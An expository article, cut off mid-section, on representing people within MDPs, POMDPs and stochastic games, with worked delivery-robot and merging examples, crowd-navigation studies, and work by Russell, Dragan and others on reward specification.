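# Modelling people in AI agents defined by states, actions and rewards

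## States, actions and rewards, and the place of people in them

Engineers who build an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually specify its task in three parts. They list the states the world can be in and the actions the agent can take, and they write a reward function, a rule that scores each step with a number. The agent tries to maximize its total score. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, starts from this specification, as does much of robotics. This approach works well for a chemical reactor or a board game. It is less obvious how to apply it when the task involves people, who make their own decisions, form beliefs about the agent, often know better than the designer what the agent should achieve, and change over time.

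### A robot four steps from a door

A robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor and is four steps from the door where it must deliver it. The state is the number of steps left, from 4 down to 0 when the parcel arrives. The robot has two actions, move and wait. It loses 1 point for every action, including waiting, and the action that brings the parcel to the door also earns 10 points. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On a perfect floor, moving from 4 leads to 3 with probability 1. The states, actions, transition function and reward function together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write as the tuple $(S, A, T, R)$ in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

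A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Under the policy "always move" the robot receives −1, −1, −1 and then 9, the last being the 10 for delivery less the cost of the step. The sum of the rewards is the return, here 6. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

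With $\gamma = 0.9$ the robot's return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9, or about 3.85. Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce discounting in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, because some tasks never end and their undiscounted rewards could sum to infinity. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discounted return as the expected total reward if the run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step.

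Changing the discount, a parameter the designer picks, can change what the robot does even when the parcel is wanted just as much. Suppose the robot has a third action, parking for good, which scores zero, and $\gamma$ is set to 0.5. Delivery from four steps away is now worth −0.625, so the robot parks and the parcel stays in the corridor. From three steps away, delivery is worth 0.75, so the robot goes.

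The value of a state is the return to expect from it onward. A return is always the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return after that, so values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big].$$

For a given policy, the policy's own action replaces the maximum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values working back from the door are 9 for the state one step away, −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 for the next, then 5.39, then 3.85 again. Waiting once at the start and then moving is worth only 2.47, so moving is the better action. An agent that knows the values needs to look only one step ahead. Computing them exactly is feasible for a corridor but not for backgammon, which has roughly $10^{20}$ states, so practical methods approximate them.

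If the floor is unreliable and the robot stays where it was on one attempt in five, the value of starting four steps away falls from 3.85 to 2.55. The MDP is identical whether the 0.2 in the transition function represents a slippery patch or a cleaner who steps into the robot's path one time in five.

### What the state has to contain

A process has the Markov property if, given the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't help to predict the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose the cleaner, once bumped, keeps out of the robot's way for the rest of the day. Then the number of steps to the door is no longer enough, and the designer has to add "has bumped the cleaner today" to the state. Designers can always extend the state like this in principle,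 but with people the list of things worth remembering gets long.

A related assumption is that the transition function is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. Policies can be stationary too, if the choice of action depends only on the state and not on the time. Every MDP with discounting and no fixed end has an optimal stationary policy, which is a large part of the formalism's appeal. With a fixed end, the best policy usually changes as the last step approaches. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), the computer scientist Michael Littman pointed out that a stationary transition function leaves no room for other agents who adapt. He called the resulting view "solipsistic", because it treats everyone else as part of the environment, behaving in a fixed way. A cleaner who learns the robot's timetable and reorganises the morning round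 breaks the assumption, unless the designer includes the cleaner's learning in the state.

An MDP also presumes that the agent sees the state. When it does not, the right model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and revises it after each step:

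$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, $O$ weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and the agent stays put if a wall blocks it. The agent starts out equally unsure among the three lookalike cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth cells. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent has most likely been against the eastern wall all along. The belief contains everything useful in the history,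 so the agent can treat it as a state and plan as in an MDP. Asking for directions is an action like any other, with a negative reward and an effect on what the agent believes.

### Which side of the line

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of the robot's body. So does the computation of the reward, because it defines the agent's task and must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. What the agent knows does not affect where the boundary lies, since one can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

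Within that rule, the modeller chooses where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In a driving exercise from Sutton and Barto, the actions might be pedal and wheel positions, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Choosing particular states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that whether something counts as an agent at all depends on choices like these. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity, and an earlier result that even an agent's optimal policy can depend on the boundary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

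An MDP has one agent, and everything else is environment. Unless the modeller represents people separately, the cleaner in the corridor and the customer behind the door are part of the environment, just as the floor is. So is the user of a chatbot, whose reply is treated as the environment's next output.

### Who supplies the reward

The use of a reward function rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the conjecture that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, showed that this is true only of preferences that satisfy five axioms. Even when a suitable reward function exists, somebody has to write it down. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earns points for capturing pieces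 may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The advice is sound, but following it requires a designer who knows what counts as winning.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this division of labour the "standard model". In it, he writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest." He finds the same pattern among control theorists who minimise cost functions, statisticians who minimise expected loss and economists who maximise utility or profit. He thinks it is unworkable as a basis for further progress, because designers can seldom state an objective completely and correctly once a system leaves the laboratory. Russell traces the mistake to applying to machines a definition of intelligence that people made for themselves, in which a person acts intelligently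 when their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. People are entitled to their own objectives, but he argues that machines are not and should pursue ours, about which they will necessarily be uncertain. He also finds it odd that AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that a machine knows the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet mostly went on assuming that it knows the objective.

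This argument rests on the difficulty of writing objectives, so its strength depends on the task. Russell grants that puzzles have well-defined goals. He contrasts them with recommending a medical treatment, where the preferences of the patient, relatives, doctors and insurers all matter and nobody knows them at the start.

### Dragan's two questions

In 2017 Anca Dragan, a roboticist then also at Berkeley, described both difficulties in a short essay for a general audience, *The future of AI needs to have more people in it*. Dragan asks, "Where are the people?" Autonomous cars of the time treated pedestrians, human drivers, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags alike as moving obstacles to avoid, even though a pedestrian, unlike a plastic bag, acts on decisions. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a technical companion piece, describes how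 this made cars overcautious. They never managed to merge onto a highway or got stuck at four-way stops, because they planned only to keep out of everyone's way and did not account for a driver who would brake to let them in.

Sutton and Barto's teaching example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office shows how small a part people can play in such a model. The robot can search for cans, recharge, or stand still and wait for someone to bring it one. If its battery runs out, someone has to rescue it. The model represents these people with only two numbers, the expected count of cans per wait and a reward of −3 per rescue. The expected count stays the same however often the robot waits.

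The transition function of an MDP can describe pedestrians in as much detail as anyone can write down, so a crude model of them is the modeller's choice. Read this way, Dragan's first question criticises how people use MDPs more than the mathematics, at least until pedestrians start adapting to the agent.

That reply does not help with the second question, where the reward function comes from. Perfectly predicting what pedestrians will do does not settle how to weigh their comfort against saving a passenger a minute. Dragan observes that researchers assume they will simply be able to write a suitable reward function, and that the side effects of a bad one get worse as agents get better at optimising it. In a talk six years later, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) explained why roboticists had not worried. Their robots failed to pick things up and bumped into obstacles, and everyone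 knew what they should have done instead, so the reward function could as well have fallen "from the sky". Then DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it became clear that machines were getting good at optimising whatever objective they had. Dragan concluded that the real reward function is in a person's head, where the agent never observes it directly, and that this is as true for a language model as for a robot.

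### A field that models environments

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue more generally that the field models environments and neglects agents. The standard mathematical model of an environment is the MDP or one of its variants, but there is no standard model of an agent. An agent might run a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, but the algorithm is not a general account of what an agent is. Their other two "dogmas" are treating learning as a search that stops once it has found a solution, and taking the reward hypothesis for granted. They would drop the neglect of agents and the idea of learning as a finite search, but keep reward while recognising its limits.

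Markov decision processes (MDPs) include no standard model of a person, which matters as soon as a task involves one. A modeller who wants to treat a pedestrian as an agent rather than as part of the environment must borrow a model from economics or psychology. The pedestrian also keeps learning after the robot's training ends, while the solution to the MDP stays fixed.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, largely accept the criticism and answer it from biology. On their account, adaptation involves one process that improves performance towards a known objective and another that generates novelty without an objective, subject only to the organism staying viable. They also ask where rewards come from. In AI, an engineer provides them. For animals, one family of theories derives reward from departures from bodily set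 points, such as temperature, and attributes the set points to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon object that evolution cannot be the ultimate explanation, because it presupposes something that already maintains and copies itself. They look for that explanation in thermodynamics, in pairs of chemical processes that would each run down alone but sustain each other when coupled. By this standard, an agent whose reward an engineer wrote does not have goals of its own.

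They concede that they have not shown how such a process would arise in a brain, and that their minimal notion of agency is not a theory of human agency, so a robot's designer can do little with it yet. The contrast the paper draws is still useful. An animal's reward can be traced back through physiology and evolution to chemistry, whereas the delivery robot's reward can be traced in one step to a person.

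### Four places for a person

Dragan's technical paper includes the person in the mathematical model. The state, $x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)$, has parts for the world, the robot and the person. The robot takes actions $u_R$ and the person takes actions $u_H$. Each has a reward function that depends on what both do, $r_R(x,u_R,u_H;\theta_R)$ for the robot and $r_H(x,u_R,u_H;\theta_H)$ for the person. The parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ represent what each party wants, and neither party necessarily knows the other's.

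A person can appear in these models in four ways. They can be part of the dynamics, like the cleaner represented by a probability of 0.2 in the transition function. They can be a second player with their own actions and reward function, who steps aside or holds their ground depending on what the robot does. Facts about them, such as where they are heading or what they think the robot is doing, can be hidden state, which the robot has to infer from their behaviour, as in a POMDP. Or they can be the source of the reward, the person who knows whether the parcel should go to this door or the neighbour's. A modeller has to decide whether to write a customer's walk down the corridor into the transition function or treat it as another player's move, but under either choice the customer can also have a destination the robot cannot see and be the only one who knows where the parcel belongs.

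## A person as part of the environment's dynamics

The plain framework can contain a person, provided that the person behaves regularly enough. Write $h$ for what the person does, and suppose they choose it by a fixed policy $\pi_H(h \mid s)$. Let $T(s,a,h,s')$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the person does $h$. The agent does not choose $h$, so the designer can sum over it, weighting each possibility by its probability:

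$$T_H(s,a,s') = \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid s)\,T(s,a,h,s').$$

The same averaging works for a reward that depends on $h$. The result is an ordinary MDP with no second decision maker, and any method for solving MDPs will solve it.

In another version of the delivery robot example, the robot starts four steps from the door on a perfect floor, and a person steps in front of it with probability 0.3 at each time step. If the robot moves while the person is there, they bump and the robot stays where it was. A move from three steps away therefore takes the robot to two steps away with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and leaves it at three with probability 0.3. With a discount of 0.9, the value of starting four steps away is 1.71, compared with 3.85 in an empty corridor.

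### What the sum takes for granted

The sum is exact if the person's policy is stationary, depends only on what the state records, and does not depend on the agent's policy. It is still exact if the person also reacts to the agent's current action, since the designer can write $\pi_H(h \mid s,a)$ and sum as before. But a person might walk in front of the robot because they have learned that it always brakes. They are then responding to its policy, so $T_H$ changes whenever the designer changes that policy, and the designer has no fixed table to optimise against.

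A single probability can't describe a person whose behaviour depends on memory, like the cleaner who keeps away after a bump. Suppose the person enters with probability 0.3 before the bump and 0.1 after it. A designer who estimated one probability from a day's records would get a value in between, which is wrong both before and after the bump.

Adding a yes-or-no entry for a past bump to the state fixes this. Being four steps away is then worth 2.50 points before a bump and 3.25 after one. But this makes a bump at that distance worth 0.75 points to the robot, so an optimal policy will seek one out whenever doing so loses less reward than that. Unless the reward function penalises bumps, the more accurate model of the person therefore gives the robot a reason to bump into people.

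Adding memory to the state also increases the number of states quickly. One yes-or-no entry doubles it. If the person responds to everything that they and the agent did over the last ten steps, and each has two actions, the number of states grows by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. Each new state needs its own estimate of what the person does there, and some states come up rarely. For example, a robot that seldom bumps into anyone collects little evidence about how people behave afterwards.

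In *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) studied a driving problem in which two cars have to swap lanes on a short stretch of highway and either may go first. They modelled the other driver's next action as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the whole interaction so far and on the robot car's own next action. As they note, this gives an MDP only if the transition probabilities may depend on the full history. They trained a neural network to learn the distribution from 1,105 lane swaps between pairs of people in a driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, the robot car simulated nearly 100,000 human responses, looking 1.5 seconds ahead, and chose the actions with the lowest average cost.

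Such a distribution can have two peaks, one for a driver who speeds up and one for a driver who brakes. A single best guess has to ignore one of them or fall somewhere in between that matches neither. The method needs no theory of what the driver wants, but Schmerling and colleagues concede that it needs significantly more data than a model built on such a theory. They also would not trust any interactive prediction over a long horizon.

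### Moving obstacles and the freezing robot

The usual method in crowd navigation was much cruder. The robot forecast each pedestrian's path separately, for example by assuming constant velocity, and then looked for a route that avoided all the forecast paths. In the sum above, the person's policy could therefore depend on their own position and speed but not on the robot's position.

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People walk through the same crowds without much difficulty, so a safe path usually exists.

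Uncertainty is the obvious suspect. A constant-velocity forecast gets vaguer with every second, until the regions where pedestrians might be cover the floor. Many researchers therefore worked on better forecasts of individuals or capped the uncertainty by hand. In a doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), Trautman showed that this cannot be enough. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1,\dots,f_n$ the pedestrians' paths, $z$ the observations so far, and $c$ a cost that counts the length of the robot's path and penalises collisions. The planner minimises

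$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;p(f_1,\dots,f_n \mid z)\;df_1\cdots df_n.$$

If the planner has perfect forecasts, $p$ puts all its weight on a single path for each pedestrian. The floor area is fixed, so these paths fill it as $n$ grows, and the cost of the best remaining route rises without limit. Imperfect forecasts make this worse because they spread the pedestrians' predicted positions over more of the floor. The problem arises because the planner assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the pedestrians' paths. When two people walk towards it side by side, a robot that plans this way goes all the way round them, although they would have moved apart. In one cafeteria run, such a robot swung so wide that it hit the wall.

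One could let the forecast depend on the robot's path, but Trautman warns that a robot which expects everyone to give way will be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths jointly:

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n \mid z)\;\propto\;\prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z)\;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{t}\Big(1-\alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(t)^2/2h^2}\Big).$$

The first product contains the separate forecasts, including the robot's. In the second, $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between walkers $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, $h$ here is the width of the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly closeness lowers the probability. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are at the same point, 0.40 at distance $h$ and almost 1 at three times that distance. Combinations of paths in which walkers nearly collide therefore become improbable,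 and those in which they make room for each other become relatively more probable. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, observes the crowd again and replans. If a pedestrian fails to give way, the new observations soon outweigh the expectation that the pedestrian will do so.

Trautman first tried this on video of pedestrians at a university building in Zurich, giving the planners the starting point and destination of someone who had walked through the crowd. In all ten runs, the joint planner found a shorter path than a planner with independent forecasts. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 403 for the independent planner and 378 for the pedestrians. The people in the video could not react to the robot, but they had made room for the real pedestrian, so the test could only check whether the planner anticipated that gap.

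The better test took place in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The planner with independent forecasts was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the joint planner in 19% of 108. A run counted as unsafe if Trautman, who followed a few metres behind, had to stop the robot because a collision looked imminent. Trautman invented the joint planner, so he was judging his own work, and he acknowledges that having a person so close to the robot probably influenced the crowd. Part of the gap also arose because the independent planner tended to creep along the walls of the test area, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. Still, the difference is large, and it appeared at moderate densities. The independent planner was unsafe more than half the time from about 0.3 people per square metre. Above 0.8, both planners failed consistently.

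### Crowd navigation in 2026

*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) observes that many simulators in which robots learn to navigate still treat the crowd as external obstacles, or generate pedestrians' paths without regard to the robot. A robot cannot learn in such a simulator that people make room for it.

Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, also forecast each pedestrian separately, using a linear model of that pedestrian's own motion which the planner keeps refitting. Unlike other obstacles, each pedestrian has a personal space that is longer in front than behind and grows with the pedestrian's speed relative to the robot. In simulation, the robot overlapped with this space 2.11% of the time, against 22.84% when it handled pedestrians like any other obstacle.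 A difference in this direction is unsurprising, because only the first version had the personal space among its constraints. The planner also widens its safety margins when its recent forecasts have been poor. In 300 paired runs with a moving obstacle, this adjustment cut the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0% to 1.33% and added 0.68 seconds per trip.

Other recent systems include information about the pedestrian's past behaviour in the state. *PRISM* (2026) infers from each pedestrian's movements how they tend to interact, including how readily they yield, and gives the planner that estimate. Collisions fell in all five simulated conditions, but the simulated pedestrians differed in only one parameter, and the system has not yet been tested on data from real pedestrians. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) makes a similar inference and uses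 it to adjust how far ahead the robot plans, which is meant to prevent freezing. *HiCrowd* (2026) instead has the robot find a group of pedestrians heading in a suitable direction and follow them. This worked without retraining in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested how far a robot can count on people to make room. Their 80 participants worked in pairs, building towers of blocks around a square 3.5 metres wide while a robot kept crossing their paths. The robot used a different human model in each of five trials. In one it ignored people. In the others it assumed that they would stand still, assumed that they would move at constant velocity, predicted everyone's paths jointly with a neural network, or used a planner that assumes people share the work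 of avoiding collisions.

More accurate forecasts did not make the people and robot more productive together. They were more productive when the robot ignored people than when it used either of the models that allow for cooperation, although participants reported more discomfort with the robot that ignored them than with the one using the neural network. Stratton and colleagues also measured how far each party changed course to avert a collision, with zero as neutral. At the University of Michigan the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people moved slightly towards a collision. In Toulouse, where the robot weighed 227 kilograms instead of 25, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. The researchers suspect that people find a small robot easier to ignore, but they could not separate the effect of the robot's size from that of other differences between the sites.

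This doesn't show that independent forecasts are safe in dense crowds, because two people in that square make about 0.16 per square metre, roughly half the density at which Trautman's independent planner became unsafe in most runs. But a model that treats the robot as just another walker may well overestimate how much people who are busy with something else will adjust to it.

### A person and a rolling ball

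Once the designer has summed over the person's actions, the model represents a pedestrian in the same way as a rolling ball, as a set of probabilities in the transition function. Both can respond to the robot, since even a ball moves if the robot kicks it. The reward function can make hitting a person far worse than hitting a ball, but the model still treats the movement of both as mechanical.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett located the difference between a person and a falling stone in how we best explain each. With the stone we take the physical stance and calculate from the laws of physics. With a person we take the intentional stance, which means predicting what they do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain the stone more simply, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola.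 A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent (here any system with a goal, which could be a person) by the function it optimises. $M_d$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, and $M_g$ is the same average over many possible goals, allowing for some mistakes in pursuing them. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

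$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It compared two explanations of the triangle's movements: a device, which could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, and an agent, which could want to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by nearly a thousand to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

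In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did much better than the device description when the model allowed an agent to change goals occasionally, but the device description did better when the model held the goal fixed. A robot that assumes fixed goals would likewise mistake a pedestrian for a device if they turned back halfway across the road because they had left their keys at home.

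Including a person in the transition function means describing them as a device rather than as someone with a goal. This can be perfectly accurate, and for someone walking unobstructed to an exit, a constant-velocity model is hard to improve on. But if the robot parks in the way, a rule fitted to unobstructed walking predicts that the pedestrian will walk into it, while a model based on their destination predicts that they will walk around it. A practical reason to prefer the goal-based description is that it carries over to situations that are not in the data.

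The test's result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how probable the observer takes each to be beforehand. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include every possible program, some of those programs will contain an interpreter for agents, so the device description can never be much longer than the agent description. The test can therefore distinguish agents from devices only for an observer with limits.

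*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether something is an agent depends on more than the choice of boundary. Abel and colleagues' definition also requires an agent to be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to reach them, and they argue that each of these conditions requires a prior choice too. Whether something has goals depends on what counts as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Similarly, whether a pedestrian who always steps aside for robots is adapting depends on whether a change of direction counts as adaptation or only a change in the rule the pedestrian follows. Treating the pedestrian as part of the environment's dynamics takes the second view.

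Some choices may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice, but they leave open which principle is right. An engineer can at least compare how well two descriptions predict what happens when the robot does something new.

### Models of people that nobody wrote

Designers can also skip the human model and simply train an agent until it copes with people. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions such an agent has a model anyway. They consider agents that accept goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and that achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. From the policy alone, one can then recover an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ with

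$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. In the corridor, the agent could choose between a goal that it meets if the person blocks at most $k$ of its next hundred moves from a given spot, and one that it meets if the person blocks more. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to meet, so the value of $k$ at which it switches shows how often the person blocks it. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound puts the estimate within about 0.07 of the true value of 0.3.

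The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other, so the robot would have to go back for more parcels. The transition probabilities must be stationary, the agent must see the whole state, and its policy must be deterministic. The competence requirement seems less strict in practice. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. But an agent that cares only about the next step can act optimally even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

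If the person's policy meets the premises for summing it into the dynamics, the transition probabilities are partly facts about the person. A sufficiently general agent therefore has an implicit model of the person, even if nobody wrote one or trained the agent to predict people. The model has to contain the 0.3, but it need not include whether the person was chatting or tying a shoelace, or why. It can also miss rare behaviour, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road, which is what a car most needs to anticipate. For something a person does once in a thousand times, the bound with the same $n$ and $\delta$ allows an error nearly five times the probability.

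The result also does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. Where people adapt to the agent's policy, there is no single set of transition probabilities to recover. Full observation is just as hard to achieve, since an agent cannot see a pedestrian's destination. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables to be equally capable.

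## A person as a decision maker with goals of their own

A driver who brakes when an autonomous car edges towards the gap in front of them is responding to the car, and they brake because they want something, such as not to crash. A stochastic game can represent both facts. Like an MDP, it has states and a transition function, but it has two or more decision makers, whose joint actions determine the next state. With one agent and one person, the transition function is still $T(s,a,h,s')$, and the two have separate reward functions, $r_R(s,a,h)$ and $r_H(s,a,h)$, which both depend on the agent's action $a$ and the person's action $h$. If both follow fixed policies, the value of a state to either party $i$ obeys a familiar-looking equation:

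$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_i(s,a,h) + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big], \qquad i \in \{R,H\}.$$

Each party's expected reward now depends on both parties' policies, so the policy that earns the agent the most depends on the person's policy, and vice versa. A best response is a policy that earns the most given the other party's policy, and two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the group. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), an overview of reinforcement learning with several agents, points out that agents who each maximise their own reward may not produce an efficient collective outcome.

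Suppose a self-driving car needs to merge in front of a human driver. The car can nudge into the lane or wait, and the driver can yield or hold their speed. The driver loses 1 point by yielding. If they hold their speed, they lose nothing when the car waits, but 4 points when it nudges in, because of the near miss. The car gains 5 points if it nudges in and the driver yields, loses 2 if it nudges in and has to abort, and loses 1 if it waits. The table lists the car's reward first and the driver's second.

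| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car nudges | 5, −1 | −2, −4 |
| Car waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The car nudging and the driver yielding is an equilibrium, because each does best given what the other does. The car waiting and the driver holding speed is another. In a third, both act at random, with the car nudging a quarter of the time and the driver yielding one time in seven.

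### Why not simply solve the game

In the 2017 technical paper that sets out the two-player formulation, Dragan gives three reasons not to predict people by assuming that they play such a game rationally. One is the amount of computation. If each party has five actions and the game lasts ten steps, there are nearly ten million action sequences for each and about $10^{14}$ pairs of them, without counting plans that react to what happens. Real cars steer and accelerate continuously, and neither party knows the other's reward function.

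Another reason is that the game usually has many equilibria when the two reward functions differ, so computing them all would still not reveal which one the person has in mind. In the merging game, a wrong guess makes the car either wait unnecessarily or move in front of a driver who isn't going to brake. Dragan's remaining reason is that, even with unlimited computation and a single equilibrium, equilibrium play would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions, such as how to take a mug from someone's hand.

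Dragan and various collaborators instead simplified the person until a robot could predict them quickly enough to act on the prediction.

### A partner who wants the same thing

The easiest simplification is to assume that the person has the same reward function as the robot, and that both know it. Write $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ for the sequences of actions that the robot and the person take from the starting state $x^0$, and $R_R$ for the robot's total reward. The robot then computes one plan for both of them,

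$$(\mathbf{u}_R^*,\mathbf{u}_H^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H} R_R(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H),$$

as though the person were an extra pair of arms it could move. People depart from such a plan almost at once, so the robot has to keep recomputing it from wherever they have ended up.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested how well this works in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, as most of the others had failed attention checks. Each participant directed a cartoon figure around a screen with five or six tasks on it, alongside a virtual robot. Either could do some of the tasks alone, but other tasks needed both there at once. The aim was to finish all the tasks as fast as possible, which is a travelling-salesman problem with two travellers.

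One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its half of that plan unless that became impossible. Another recomputed the plan each time the person finished a task. Teams with the replanning robot finished 0.52 seconds sooner on average, and participants rated it 0.72 points higher on a seven-point scale. A robot that also guessed the person's next task from their movement saved another 0.47 seconds.

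The replanning robot still wrongly assumed that the person would behave optimally from then on. Liu and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because the robot acted on each false prediction only until the next correction. The experiment also favoured the assumption of a shared reward. Participants earned bonuses for finishing quickly, so they had the same goal as the robot, and the program moved their figures once they had clicked on a task.

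A more realistic partner shares the robot's goal but looks only at the present step. Dragan describes a study in which a robot handed people objects to put somewhere. Both parties' reward was the person's comfort, but the model assumed that people choose whatever grip is most comfortable at the moment of the handover:

$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r_R(x^t,u_R^t,u_H^t).$$

The robot then chooses its own actions to maximise the total reward, given that the person will respond in this way. Suppose that gripping a mug by the handle causes the person 1 point of discomfort now and 6 at the shelf, where they will have to twist their wrist, while gripping it by the body causes 2 now and 1 later. A person who considers only the immediate discomfort takes the handle and suffers 7 points in all. If the robot turns the mug so that reaching the handle causes 3 points of discomfort now, the same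 person takes the body, for a total of 3. The robot has improved the outcome without saying anything, by making the handle less attractive. In a follow-up by Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, the robot estimates what each individual finds comfortable from how they take the objects it offers.

### A driver who responds to the car

Other drivers don't share the car's goal, because they have their own destinations. For this case, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the driver a separate reward function $R_H$ but kept the driver's reasoning simple. The driver takes the car's plan as fixed and computes a best response to it, and the car chooses its plan with that response in mind:

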